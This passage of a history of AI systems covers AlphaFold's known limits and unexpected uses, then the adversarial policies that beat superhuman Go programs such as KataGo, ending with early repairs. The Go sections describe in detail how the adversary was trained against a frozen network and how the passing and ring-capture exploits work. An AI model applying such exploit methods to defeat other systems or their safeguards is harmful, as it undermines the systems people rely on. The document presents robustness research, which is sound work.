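DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code on 15 July 2021. A week later it opened a free database with predicted structures for 98.5% of human proteins. Thousands of biologists could now try the program on proteins and questions that CASP had not covered. DeepMind had also stated what the program could not do. The failures it had announced may have disappointed some users, but they did not surprise the developers.

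### The limits DeepMind stated

In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the developers named the need for about 30 related sequences as one of the system's two main weaknesses. It had already caused trouble in CASP14, though having more than about 100 sequences adds little. To see how much the sequences mattered, the team reran the CASP14 proteins without two large sequence databases. Leaving out either one lowered the average GDT_TS by less than a point, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

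AlphaFold was also much weaker on protein chains whose shape depends mostly on contact with different proteins. The team expected AlphaFold's ideas to carry over readily to "a future system" that would predict such complexes.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank for a given protein, so it gives one shape even for a protein that has several. FEBS Network's *AlphaFold protein structure predictions* lists this among the method's limits, and adds that the models leave out metals, drugs and other non-protein parts. The AlphaFold database's help page warned that DeepMind had not validated the system for predicting the effects of mutations.

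Some outsiders had drawn up a similar list before the release. In *DeepMind and CASP14*, written four days after the CASP14 announcement, the protein crystallographer Helliwell expected that experiments would still be needed to show where metals and drugs bind and how proteins move. He also noted that CASP's press release had called complexes "a next frontier".

### Complexes from a program for single chains

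Users got past the limit on complexes almost at once by presenting two proteins to AlphaFold as one. Some joined the sequences with a long stretch of flexible filler residues. Others joined them directly but made the residue numbers jump, so that the first protein might end at 150 and the second begin at 351. AlphaFold uses these numbers to calculate the distance between residues along the chain, and it treats all large distances alike. After the jump, the numbering no longer leads the network to place the end of one protein beside the start of the other, and it packs the two together like parts of a single long protein.

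AlphaFold can predict how separate chains fit together because the same chemistry holds together both the parts of one chain and separate chains. Many of the training structures also came from complexes, which probably explains why AlphaFold could already predict the CASP14 protein that takes its shape only when three copies join.

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, called the results of these simple changes to the input "surprisingly accurate". DeepMind had meanwhile trained a separate version on complexes, AlphaFold-Multimer. The developers had expected the ability to predict complexes to come with a later system, but the one they had released already had it. The system therefore exceeded their expectations, though only mildly, and the word "surprisingly" dates from three years later. AlQuraishi's forecast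 that complexes had become an engineering problem held up well.

In *Unlocking the secrets of SARS-CoV-2 nsp3 by combining experiments with AlphaFold2* (2026), researchers ran AlphaFold 2 on every region of nsp3, a large protein, from three coronaviruses. The predictions led them to a previously unknown domain (a part that folds separately) and suggested that six copies of the protein's end section join together. Laboratory experiments supported both findings.

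### Low confidence as a sign of disorder

Many proteins contain disordered stretches, which have no fixed shape. By one estimate, these make up 37 to 50% of the residues in human proteins. AlphaFold still has to give every residue a position, so the shape it predicts for a disordered stretch is meaningless. Its confidence score, pLDDT, turned out to identify these stretches well.

DeepMind's own team was the first to report that low pLDDT can indicate disorder. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) found that pLDDT was much lower for residues that experimenters had failed to see, often because those residues move about. They tested the score on 178,124 residues from a benchmark for programs that predict disorder. The area under the curve was 0.897, meaning that a randomly chosen disordered residue has a lower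 pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time. That was competitive with the best specialised program. Another AlphaFold output, trained to predict whether an experiment would locate a residue, reached 0.921.

Although DeepMind did not train pLDDT to detect disorder, disordered regions probably score low because pLDDT estimates how well a prediction would match an experimental structure, and a region that keeps moving has no single structure to match. The alignment also gives little evidence of which residues in the region touch, so the network has no basis for a confident prediction.

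Researchers outside DeepMind repeated the test. *AlphaFold2: A Role for Disordered Protein/Region Prediction?* also found that pLDDT identified disordered regions better than conventional predictors did, with the best cutoff at 68 or 76 depending on the test set. According to *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, 78% of the human protein residues that another method predicted to be disordered had a pLDDT below 50. This is weaker evidence because it compares one prediction with another.

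AlphaFold can also be confident about disordered regions. *SETH predicts nuances of residue disorder from protein embeddings* used laboratory measurements that grade how disordered each residue is, and found that AlphaFold was often confident about regions where they suggested at least 30 disordered residues in a row. The paper suggests that these regions may be disordered when the protein is alone but take a shape when it binds to others, as it may have done in AlphaFold's training structures. The analysis supporting this explanation was very small.

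Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues also warned that a low score may mark a region that folds only inside a complex. Some low scores occur where a fixed structure exists but AlphaFold fails to predict it. A biologist can therefore use the score to identify regions that are probably disordered, but needs an experiment to settle any particular case.

The developers found this ability themselves and reported it within a week of releasing the code, so it cannot have surprised them after release. Nobody had planned it, though, and *Unlocking the secrets of SARS-CoV-2 nsp3* describes using pLDDT as a sign of disorder as "not intended".

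### Newly designed proteins

Biologists also design proteins that do not exist in nature, for example to bind to a virus. There was good reason to expect AlphaFold to be of little use for this. The proteins in CASP14 had all evolved, so the contest provided no evidence about engineered ones, a point UVA Research Computing repeats from Wikipedia. DeepMind had also said that AlphaFold normally needs an alignment of 30 sequences, and a designed protein has no relatives, so its alignment contains only its own sequence.

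Designers nevertheless came to use AlphaFold as a filter. They choose a shape, have a program write sequences that should fold into it, and give AlphaFold each sequence without the intended shape. They keep the sequences whose predicted structure matches the design and has a high pLDDT. Designers can write thousands of sequences on a computer but can make and test only some of them, so discarding many bad ones first saves months of work.

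There is some direct evidence that AlphaFold predicts designed proteins correctly. Crystallographers have solved the X-ray structure of one by starting from AlphaFold's prediction, a method that fails unless the starting model is close to the real structure. AlphaFold may not need related proteins in these cases because designed proteins are unusually simple. Evolution keeps awkward features that a protein needs to function, whereas a designer can choose a sequence that favours one shape as strongly as possible.

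The sceptics were right that CASP14 had not tested this, but that was weak evidence that AlphaFold would fail. The filter checks what shape a sequence would take if it folded, not whether the protein is stable enough to fold at all.

### Single mutations

Replacing one amino acid can make a protein unstable, which is how many inherited diseases arise. Researchers measure this as a change in folding energy, written ΔΔG. AlphaFold does not output an energy, but Pak, Markhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability*, thought its confidence scores might serve as a substitute. A protein folds into a shape because that shape is stable, so AlphaFold might report lower confidence when a mutation makes that shape unstable.

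One study ran AlphaFold on the normal and mutated sequences for 1,154 mutations in 73 proteins. It compared the change in pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, with the laboratory-measured ΔΔG, the change in folding energy. At the mutated residue the correlation was −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation, too little to judge a particular mutation by. For the average pLDDT of the whole protein, the correlation was 0.02, no different from zero. A second test compared pLDDT with brightness in 796 mutants of a green fluorescent jellyfish protein and found a correlation of 0.17.

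pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, seems to carry a little information about how a mutation affects stability. Among mutations that made a protein less stable, 87% lowered the score at the mutated residue, but the size of the drop was unrelated to the size of the effect. Pak and colleagues tested only this score, so their result does not rule out that AlphaFold moves the atoms around a mutation in the right direction.

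AlphaFold's training explains much of the failure. *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?* points out that there is no database of mutations that disrupt structure, so AlphaFold bases its predictions mainly on normal sequences. For a protein of 100 residues with 1,000 related sequences, a mutation changes one entry in an alignment of about 100,000, and every other entry still supports the normal shape. AlphaFold was also trained on few chains that fail to fold, because the Protein Data Bank consists mostly of proteins that folded well enough for someone to determine their structure.

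According to Pak and colleagues, DeepMind had warned users on the database's help page that AlphaFold "is not expected to produce an unfolded protein structure" from a sequence with a destabilising mutation. They ran the test anyway because expectations of the program were so high. DeepMind had helped raise them. Helliwell quotes an earlier statement in which the company mentioned diseases caused by a mutation in a single gene and suggested that a tool like AlphaFold might help researchers predict the shape of the protein concerned. That could mean the healthy protein, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean the mutated one.

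DeepMind eventually built a separate model, AlphaMissense, to predict whether a mutation is likely to cause disease. The AlphaFold database added AlphaMissense's scores in May 2024 (Harrus, 2024, *New Resource for Protein Variant Analysis*).

### Proteins with more than one fold

A few proteins switch between two quite different folds, for instance when they bind another molecule. Users can sometimes get AlphaFold to produce both folds by giving it only part of the alignment, or by running it many times from different random starting points, and looking for a second shape among the results. If this works because the alignment holds evidence for both folds, it should also work on proteins whose second fold was not in the training data, but it should fail on them if AlphaFold is reproducing a structure it trained on.

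Lauren Porter, who studies proteins that switch between folds, and her colleagues tested whether AlphaFold could predict the switch. Chemistry World reports that the methods they tried found it in one of seven proteins new to the program. AlphaFold 3 also did not predict the paired form of XCL1, an immune protein that alternates between two folds. Porter concluded that AlphaFold was relying on memorised structures instead of evidence of which residues had evolved together.

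One success in seven is a poor result, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to 58%. Memorisation also cannot explain most of what AlphaFold does. DeepMind tested it on 3,144 chains that had no close match among its training structures, and half of the predictions were within about 1.5 ångströms of the experimental structure. A program that only looked up stored answers would not have achieved this accuracy. It seems more likely that AlphaFold learned general rules for finding the one best-supported shape, and that it often needs to have seen a second shape to predict that one too.

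DeepMind had partly warned users of this failure by telling them to expect a single structure. The success of the early attempts led some users to expect more, so the later results disappointed them.

### How far to trust a confident prediction

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues compared pLDDT with the real accuracy of 2.76 million residues in structures that were newer than the training data. On average the two agreed closely. The line through the data is

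true lDDT ≈ 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

so residues with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 89. For individual residues the match was looser. The correlation was 0.73, which leaves almost half of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Above 90, AlphaFold pointed the side chain in the right direction about 80% of the time. One side chain in five was therefore wrong even in the most confident predictions. A chemist fitting a drug into a pocket depends on those side chains. Drug Discovery News reports that the detail at binding sites is often too inaccurate for confident decisions about chemistry.

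This test used only residues that experimenters had located, so it could not detect the error that *SETH* found, in which AlphaFold assigns high confidence to a region that has no fixed structure.

pLDDT also reflects only local accuracy, as *Fold or flop* (2026), a check of AlphaFold's predictions for whole organisms, stresses. DeepMind therefore added a second estimate, pTM, for the arrangement of the whole chain. It tested this on 151 long proteins that had no good match in the archive. The estimate had a correlation of 0.84 with the true score. Some of the proteins for which it was far too high were real errors, while others looked like alternative shapes that the protein might also take.

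DeepMind had learned before CASP14 that a prediction could be close to the truth and still miss what a biologist needed. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (Saplakoglu, 2024) reports that the team collected about 50 papers from leading journals in which a new structure had revealed how a protein worked. AlphaFold's predictions were close to all the published structures but lacked key details that the experimenters had based their conclusions on. Jumper compared it to finishing a race and finding out there was a second half. The team spent six months on small improvements, repeated the test shortly before CASP14, and was satisfied.

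Few developers test a system this way, against how people will use it as well as against a score. Later complaints about binding sites suggest that the testing did not cover every use. Crystallographers, however, have used the predictions to solve structures from X-ray data in cases where every starting model built from known structures had failed. Janet Thornton, a structural biologist who had followed the field since the 1970s, told Saplakoglu that she had expected AlphaFold 2 "to fall down" but had found it remarkably successful.

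### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, metals and small molecules such as drugs. It was designed to address many of the gaps that Helliwell had listed in 2020. One test used 428 recently solved structures of proteins bound to small molecules, and counted a prediction as correct if it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 did far better than Vina, a standard program for this task, even though only Vina used the protein's solved structure.

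AlphaFold 3 builds structures by diffusion, the method behind many image generators. During training, the developers shift the atoms of a known structure at random, and the network learns to put them back. To make a prediction, the network starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step. This let the team drop most of the special rules about chemical bonds that AlphaFold 2 had needed. Such rules would have been hard to write for every kind of molecule.

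It also brought new errors, which Abramson and colleagues set out in their paper:

- **Mirror images.** Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that behave differently in the body. AlphaFold 3 produced the wrong form in 4.4% of cases in the test on small molecules, although it had received the correct one as input.
- **Overlapping atoms.** The program sometimes puts two atoms, or even two whole chains, in the same place. Almost all the remaining cases were very large complexes of protein with DNA or RNA.
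- **Invented structure.** Diffusion yields sharp local detail even where the network is uncertain, so disordered regions can come out as compact, plausible-looking folds.
- **Too few shapes.** Cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs target, is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when a drug is. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases.

AlphaFold 2 drew disordered regions as long, loose ribbons that no biologist would mistake for a fold, though nobody had designed it to do so. AlphaFold 3's change of method removed this behaviour, and the program could invent structure in those regions instead. The team restored much of the earlier behaviour by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions, ribbons included, to the training data. They also adjusted the ranking to favour predictions with more of the chain exposed. AlphaFold 3 still usually gives invented regions very low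 confidence. Improving a system can remove a useful ability that nobody planned, and developers will notice the loss only if they test for it.

Antibodies, the immune system's proteins that recognise invaders, also remained difficult. AlphaFold 3 was much better than AlphaFold-Multimer at predicting how they bind their targets. To get the best results, however, the team ran the program from 1,000 random starting points instead of the usual five and kept the prediction with the highest confidence. Accuracy was still rising at 1,000. Users who run it from only five get noticeably lower accuracy than the headline figure.

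Outsiders then looked for weaknesses that the averages hid. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* (2026) objects that DeepMind did not break down the 4.4% rate of mirror-image errors by type of molecule. Sugars are the obvious concern because they have many points where such an error can occur. If a tenth of the test molecules were sugars and all the errors fell on them, the rate for sugars would be 44%. DeepMind's paper gives some reason for the concern. Its example of a mirror-image error is a sugar, and AlphaFold 3 predicted only 46% of single sugar units and 42% of longer sugar chains attached to proteins to within 2 ångströms.

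RNA is a similar case. In *Has AlphaFold3 achieved success for RNA?* (2025), researchers compared AlphaFold 3 with ten other methods on five test sets, and it did better than most of them. It did best on long RNAs from the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, and the researchers suspected this was because it had trained on RNAs from the same families. They concluded that it was not yet as successful with RNA as with proteins. Abramson and colleagues had earlier tested it on ten RNA molecules from CASP15, the 2022 contest, and it beat the best automatic program but not the best group of human experts.

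The paper's list covered, at least in general terms, most of the problems users found with AlphaFold 3 in its first two years. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the database, warns users about the same problem with shapes and adds in its guide that running the program more times does not guarantee other shapes. Outsiders mostly measured how much worse the known problems were for particular kinds of molecule.

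CASP is holding its seventeenth round in 2026 and has not yet published the results. The organisers now favour proteins that are hard for AlphaFold 3 to predict, so a low average score for the program would be weak evidence of whether it has improved on the proteins that most biologists study.

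## 2020 to 2023: outsiders find how to beat superhuman Go programs

A Go program's rating shows how it does against opponents that play well in general, not how it would do against one whose only purpose is to beat it. Game theorists call the best possible such opponent a best response. They measure a player's exploitability by how much worse it does against its best response than a perfect player would do. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, because that would mean covering every position that could arise.

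### What DeepMind found in 2020

In 2020 Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind published *Approximate Exploitability*, which estimated a program's exploitability by training a second program to beat it. They kept the first program's play fixed and trained the second with AlphaZero's method. When the second program looked ahead, its search could use the first program's policy network to predict likely replies. The group included Julian Schrittwieser and Thomas Hubert, who had helped to build AlphaZero.

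In Go, they attacked a version of AlphaZero that they had trained themselves, rather than the original. The program was strong enough that its policy network alone won every game against Pachi, the open-source program that DeepMind had used as a yardstick in 2016. The trained opponent still found a reliable way to beat the program however much it searched, but took longer to find one when the program searched more.

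The trick depended on how computers score a finished game. The opponent kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. People would have removed the opponent's dead stones and counted a win for AlphaZero, but most computer Go software counts the stones where they stand, so AlphaZero lost. Its value network had rated the win as certain until the end. Its policy network gave passing a very low probability, so the search barely examined that move until the game was nearly over, much as AlphaGo's search had barely examined Lee Sedol's wedge. In one position, more search cut the estimated value of passing from 1.0 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program still passed, because by then the search had visited that move more than any other.

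Timbers and colleagues guessed that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten that passing loses there. In chess, their method beat a version from early in training but failed against versions that had trained at least twice as long. They suspected that the opponent it trained never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. If so, the failure is little evidence that those versions had no weaknesses.

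DeepMind's researchers therefore knew by 2020 that the AlphaZero method could produce a strong Go program that loses to a specially trained opponent. They also had a good reason to discount the result, since the program would have won the same games under human scoring.

### Flaws that KataGo's author knew about

David Wu, who wrote KataGo, knew of several weaknesses in programs of this kind. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, list them, drawing mostly on conversations with him:

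- **Ladders.** Programs often misjudge whether one of these long capturing sequences will work, even with thousands of visits per move. Wu wrote a routine that works out ladders and passes the answer to KataGo's network.
- **Large groups in immediate danger.** Programs occasionally miss that they can capture a very large group, or lose one, within a move or two. Wu gave the network liberty counts from an ordinary algorithm.
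- **Complicated openings.** Some lines of an opening called the Flying Dagger need unusual moves that programs fail to find. Wu added a large collection of these lines to KataGo's training.
- **Mirror Go.** A player who copies every move, reflected across the board, wins occasionally.
- **Rings.** Programs misjudge a large group that loops round and connects to itself.

Wu had dealt with the first three by hand, one at a time, which works only for flaws that somebody has noticed. The entry on rings is harder to interpret because the list first appeared after the attack that exploited them. It is therefore a recollection, and Wu does not seem to have published anything about rings beforehand. Wang and colleagues write that they hadn't known of the weakness, and that nobody knew an opponent could exploit it consistently.

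A developer who had known about it could reasonably have ignored it. Wu estimated in a forum comment in February 2023 that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. He wrote that a notable case comes up among top professionals only once every few years.

### How to train an opponent against one program

Researchers had reason to think that a superhuman program would have no such weakness. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In 2020 Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued that real games like Go become more transitive as players improve, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C. Gleave had earlier shown that an adversarial policy, his term for an opponent trained against one particular player, could defeat simulated robots in simple contests, but those robots performed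 well below human level.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on KataGo. In the game, their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training and play, it could also run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but not the network's internal parameters. Anyone with a copy of a program can query it this way. KataGo stayed frozen throughout, so it did not learn from its losses.

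The adversary's network started from random values and was much smaller than KataGo's. Training repeated this cycle:

1. The adversary plays games against the frozen KataGo.
2. On its own turns, it chooses moves with an AlphaZero-style search. Wherever the search reaches a position with KataGo to move, it draws a move at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy network.
3. Training uses only the positions in which it was the adversary's turn. If it also used KataGo's turns, the adversary would learn to imitate KataGo.
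4. When the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger KataGo, first through later versions of the network and then through versions that search more.

The second step makes traps worth playing. Suppose a trap wins the game (+1) if KataGo ignores it and loses the game (−1) if KataGo makes the right reply. If KataGo's policy network gives the right reply a probability of 5%, the trap is worth 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90, on average. An ordinary self-play search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the program itself does, so once it had found the right reply, it would rate the trap close to −1 and drop it.

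Predicting KataGo's moves from its policy network alone underestimates KataGo when it also searches. The researchers had a more accurate variant, which ran KataGo's search at each of KataGo's turns inside the adversary's search. The computation this needed rose in proportion to KataGo's visits, so they used the variant mainly to measure how much the simpler method missed.

### The passing attack

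The first version of the paper, from November 2022, reported an adversary that won more than 99% of its games when KataGo used no search, and more than half when KataGo used enough search to be nearly superhuman.

This adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It enclosed one corner of the board and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules the researchers used, a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules for computer play, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The adversary scored its corner, but KataGo scored nothing for areas that contained even one hopeless enemy stone.

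KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its network predicted a win by 135 points on average, although it was one pass away from losing by 86.

Some readers objected that KataGo was only passing when the game was plainly won, as a polite human would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the optional features that make KataGo play this way. KataGo had also trained on these rules at least as often as on any other set and received them as an input, so it should have been able to play correctly under them. This shows that the test was fair, but the flaw is still not very important, because a human opponent could not use it in a game scored by agreement.

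A little search also removed the flaw. The researchers later repeated their tests with settings closer to real matches. With 8 visits per move, KataGo won about 85% of its games against the basic adversary, and with 32 or more the adversary could not beat it. The early claim about a nearly superhuman KataGo did not hold up well.

The team then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside completely safe territory. The patched version won all 1,000 games against the passing adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, the patch was meant to force a new adversary to learn a more interesting attack.

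### A cyclic game, stage by stage

Against the patched program, training produced the cyclic attack. An expert player on the team, Kellin Pelrine, analysed a typical game in which the adversary had White and KataGo had Black with 1,600 visits per move:

1. **The opening.** White's first moves were poor. Before move 10, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage.
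2. **Move 20.** White began to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal judgment such a group is dead, because it cannot make two eyes. Elsewhere White stayed near the edges, which left the centre to Black.
3. **Move 74.** White started to use the dead stones. Black's stones around them had formed a ring that looped back and joined up with itself. Over more than a hundred moves, White slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. Black often played elsewhere, presumably because it was so strong in that area that White's moves there did not seem to need an answer.
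4. **Just before move 189.** Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found a way.
5. **Move 189.** White's move made the ring impossible to save. KataGo played on for another 109 moves, but it had lost the game.

KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate had also been slow to fall in game four against Lee, but Lee found his wedge in a single position, while the adversary could produce a ring in almost every game. Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. It had formed a ring or something very close to one in all of them, and in four it missed an available capture.

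### Why a ring fools the network

Wu gave his explanation in comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 forum post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long chain of stones, the network has to pass a running total from stone to stone through many layers.

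This works for a chain with two ends. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total from its neighbour on one side and passes the result to the other side, until the total reaches the end. A ring has no end, so the total can keep going round. If the ring has 6 liberties, the total is 6 after one lap, 12 after two and 18 after three, and the network then treats a group that is about to die as very safe. A method that handled rings correctly would have to keep track of where each count started, and Wu thought the network had too few examples of rings to learn one. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right.

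The experiments support at least the claim that the ring matters. Wu found that KataGo's mistake generally disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if he left the inner group surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar edits, sometimes changing the colour of a single stone without affecting which groups were alive. These edits strongly changed the network's internal signals in a few places in its 26th layer. The signals differed in the same places between KataGo and a later version that had trained on rings. The post expressed doubt that the miscount fully explained the mistake, since KataGo solves simpler problems about surrounded groups. Wu answered that those problems contain no large ring, so his theory predicts that KataGo would solve them.

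After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating strong versions of KataGo that played without search. It led them to build large groups, not necessarily rings, that were short of liberties. Rings became its usual method from about 270 million steps. Until nearly 500 million steps it still did badly against KataGo with search, apparently because its traps closed within a move or two and a search could look that far ahead. Later it learned to set traps that closed more slowly.

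### How much search and training it takes

The second version of the paper, the first to include the cyclic adversary, reported that it won 77.6% of games against an unpatched KataGo using 2,048 visits per move. The researchers then trained the adversary for longer, against KataGo using up to 131,072 visits. By February 2023, the third version reported that the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. The fourth version, from July 2023, kept these results and added tests of the KataGo team's attempts to fix the weakness.

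The adversary used 600 visits per move in each of these tests against the unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

In the last test, KataGo examined about 17,000 times as many positions as the adversary. That much search takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The win rates against the two strongest settings are uncertain because 50 games is a small sample. The drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure runs from about 58% to 84%. The test with 10 million visits also split the search over 1,024 parallel threads, which weakens play somewhat for a given number of visits, but KataGo was still far stronger than any human by the usual measures.

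More search helped KataGo. Pelrine took ten positions in which it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But the fully trained adversary set deeper traps when KataGo searched more. On average, KataGo's decisive mistake came 6.4 moves before the capture in games with little search, and 8.4 moves before it when KataGo used 10 million visits. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and had it search each one with 1 billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

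Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,220 days on one V100 graphics processor. The team estimated that training KataGo had taken at least 15,881 days, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much compute. An earlier adversary, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, won 94% of games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. Most of the compute went to running KataGo's search, since the adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. The passing adversary, which trained against KataGo without search, used only 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training.

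These figures matter because a team could always beat KataGo by training a better Go player. A better player should also beat weaker ones, but a member of the team who was a novice at Go beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and ended with a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu.

By the Elo formula, a player who wins 97.3% of games is about 620 points stronger than the opponent. The researchers put KataGo at about 4,500 with only 512 visits, on a scale where the best human had 3,845. The adversary would therefore rate above 5,100 based on its games against KataGo, but its games against people placed it at beginner level. Czarnecki and colleagues argued that strong play in Go is mostly transitive, but their argument does not cover an opponent like this.

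The cyclic adversary beat KataGo both with and without the patch, which matters because a patch can create weaknesses of its own. In some positions, called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass. The patched KataGo was not allowed to pass in these positions, and another adversary learned to beat it by setting them up. That adversary lost to the unpatched program.

### Other programs, and a human without a computer

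The researchers then tested the cyclic adversary, unchanged, against two other programs built with DeepMind's methods. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Critics thought these rates suggested that the flaw was mostly specific to KataGo. One commenter on the forum post argued that the attack showed "one particular AI having issues" and was not evidence about Go programs in general.

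A member of the team replied that even 3.5% was far too high for such a weak player. Someone who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 players in the world, and both programs were stronger than any human, yet the adversary lost to amateurs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo. It won its games by capturing a ring. Wu added that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third independent program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged rings in test positions he had set up by hand. The commenter withdrew the objection.

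Pelrine provided the clearest evidence that the weakness did not depend on KataGo's details. After studying the adversary's games, he carried out the attack himself without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. He also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. A human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. He later beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

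The forum post describes his method step by step. The player makes a small group inside the program's territory, lets the program surround it, and loosely surrounds the program's stones in turn. Then the player starts filling those stones' liberties, even if a normal count shows the race is lost. The program tends to play elsewhere, often with the slack moves that these programs make when they are far ahead.

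Pelrine is a strong amateur, and the post warns that most readers could not do it. But other players have since beaten KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt this way. FineArt is a Chinese program whose developers have not released it, so people can learn the method on open programs and use it on closed ones.

### Whether "superhuman" still applies

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* states its conclusion in its title. An earlier title called Go "unsolved", but the author changed it after readers pointed out that a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known, which has never been true of Go.

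One commenter found even the milder claim misleading. A program had found the strategy after training with 7 to 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and people then copied it, so in the commenter's view a human had not simply outplayed KataGo. The author replied that chess players also prepare for opponents with a computer. If a player studied Magnus Carlsen's games that way, found a winning line against one of his openings and played it, everyone would say that the player had beaten Carlsen. The commenter granted part of this but thought that training against a simulated Carlsen over millions of games would be a borderline case.

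The comparison to Carlsen also leaves out that he would avoid a new line after losing to it once or twice. The frozen KataGo could not learn from a loss, so the same trap kept working. That is a real weakness in a program that people download and leave unchanged, but it means a 14–1 score against KataGo does not measure the same thing as a 14–1 score between two humans.

Wang and colleagues kept the word "superhuman" for KataGo's capability in normal play, while calling the program less robust than human amateurs. This seems the more useful description, because KataGo is far stronger than anyone who tries to beat it by playing good Go, but it can lose to an amateur who knows the trick. The team estimated KataGo's strength by starting from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against four leading professionals and working through a chain of games between programs. However, like DeepMind's self-play ratings,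 this estimate relies on ratings carrying over from one opponent to another, and the cyclic adversary is the best evidence that they sometimes do not.

The result showed that the programs clearly understood less than outsiders had expected. The post's author had been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors understood liberties and the life and death of groups, which Go players learn as beginners. This is also a recollection, but it admits a mistake. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse their games. As far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited either flaw. People who used KataGo as a teacher played sensible moves against it, which rarely lead to large rings.

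### What the result says about AlphaGo

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not run this experiment on it. The results therefore concern the method of combining self-play, neural networks and tree search, and are not a test of the program that beat Lee Sedol.

A later DeepMind experiment comes closest to such a test. By 2022 Timbers and colleagues had trained an opponent against a different copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the opponent won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits per move. The DeepMind researchers told them that the copy came from the original code and matched AlphaZero's strength in internal tests. Wang and colleagues estimated that at 800 visits the copy's strength was somewhere between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman. The only Go trick Timbers and colleagues described in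 detail in 2020 was the one based on scoring, so these figures are weak evidence that AlphaZero also misjudged rings.

The version of AlphaGo that played Lee used convolutional networks, so if Wu is right, they had the same difficulty counting a ring's liberties. Unlike AlphaZero, it also judged positions by fast playouts. In some of those, the opponent would have captured an endangered ring, which might have lowered AlphaGo's estimate of its position in time for it to respond. Lee had no copy of the program to test for such a weakness.

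## 2022 to 2026: attempts to repair the Go programs

After Wang and colleagues published the cyclic attack, people working on Go programs knew what the weakness was and could set up a ring on the board to check whether a new version still misjudged it. The defence is also easy to explain to a novice. The player has to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The repairs are therefore a good test of whether developers can foresee a system's failures once they know what kind to look for.

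### What people expected

Wu started the first repair in December 2022 by adding ring positions to KataGo's training. Two months later, in comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he reported that the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically and were still improving. He thought the new positions were enough for KataGo to start learning "at least for some of the possible cases", but said that other cases seemed harder. Later in 2023 he titled a Reddit post "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now".

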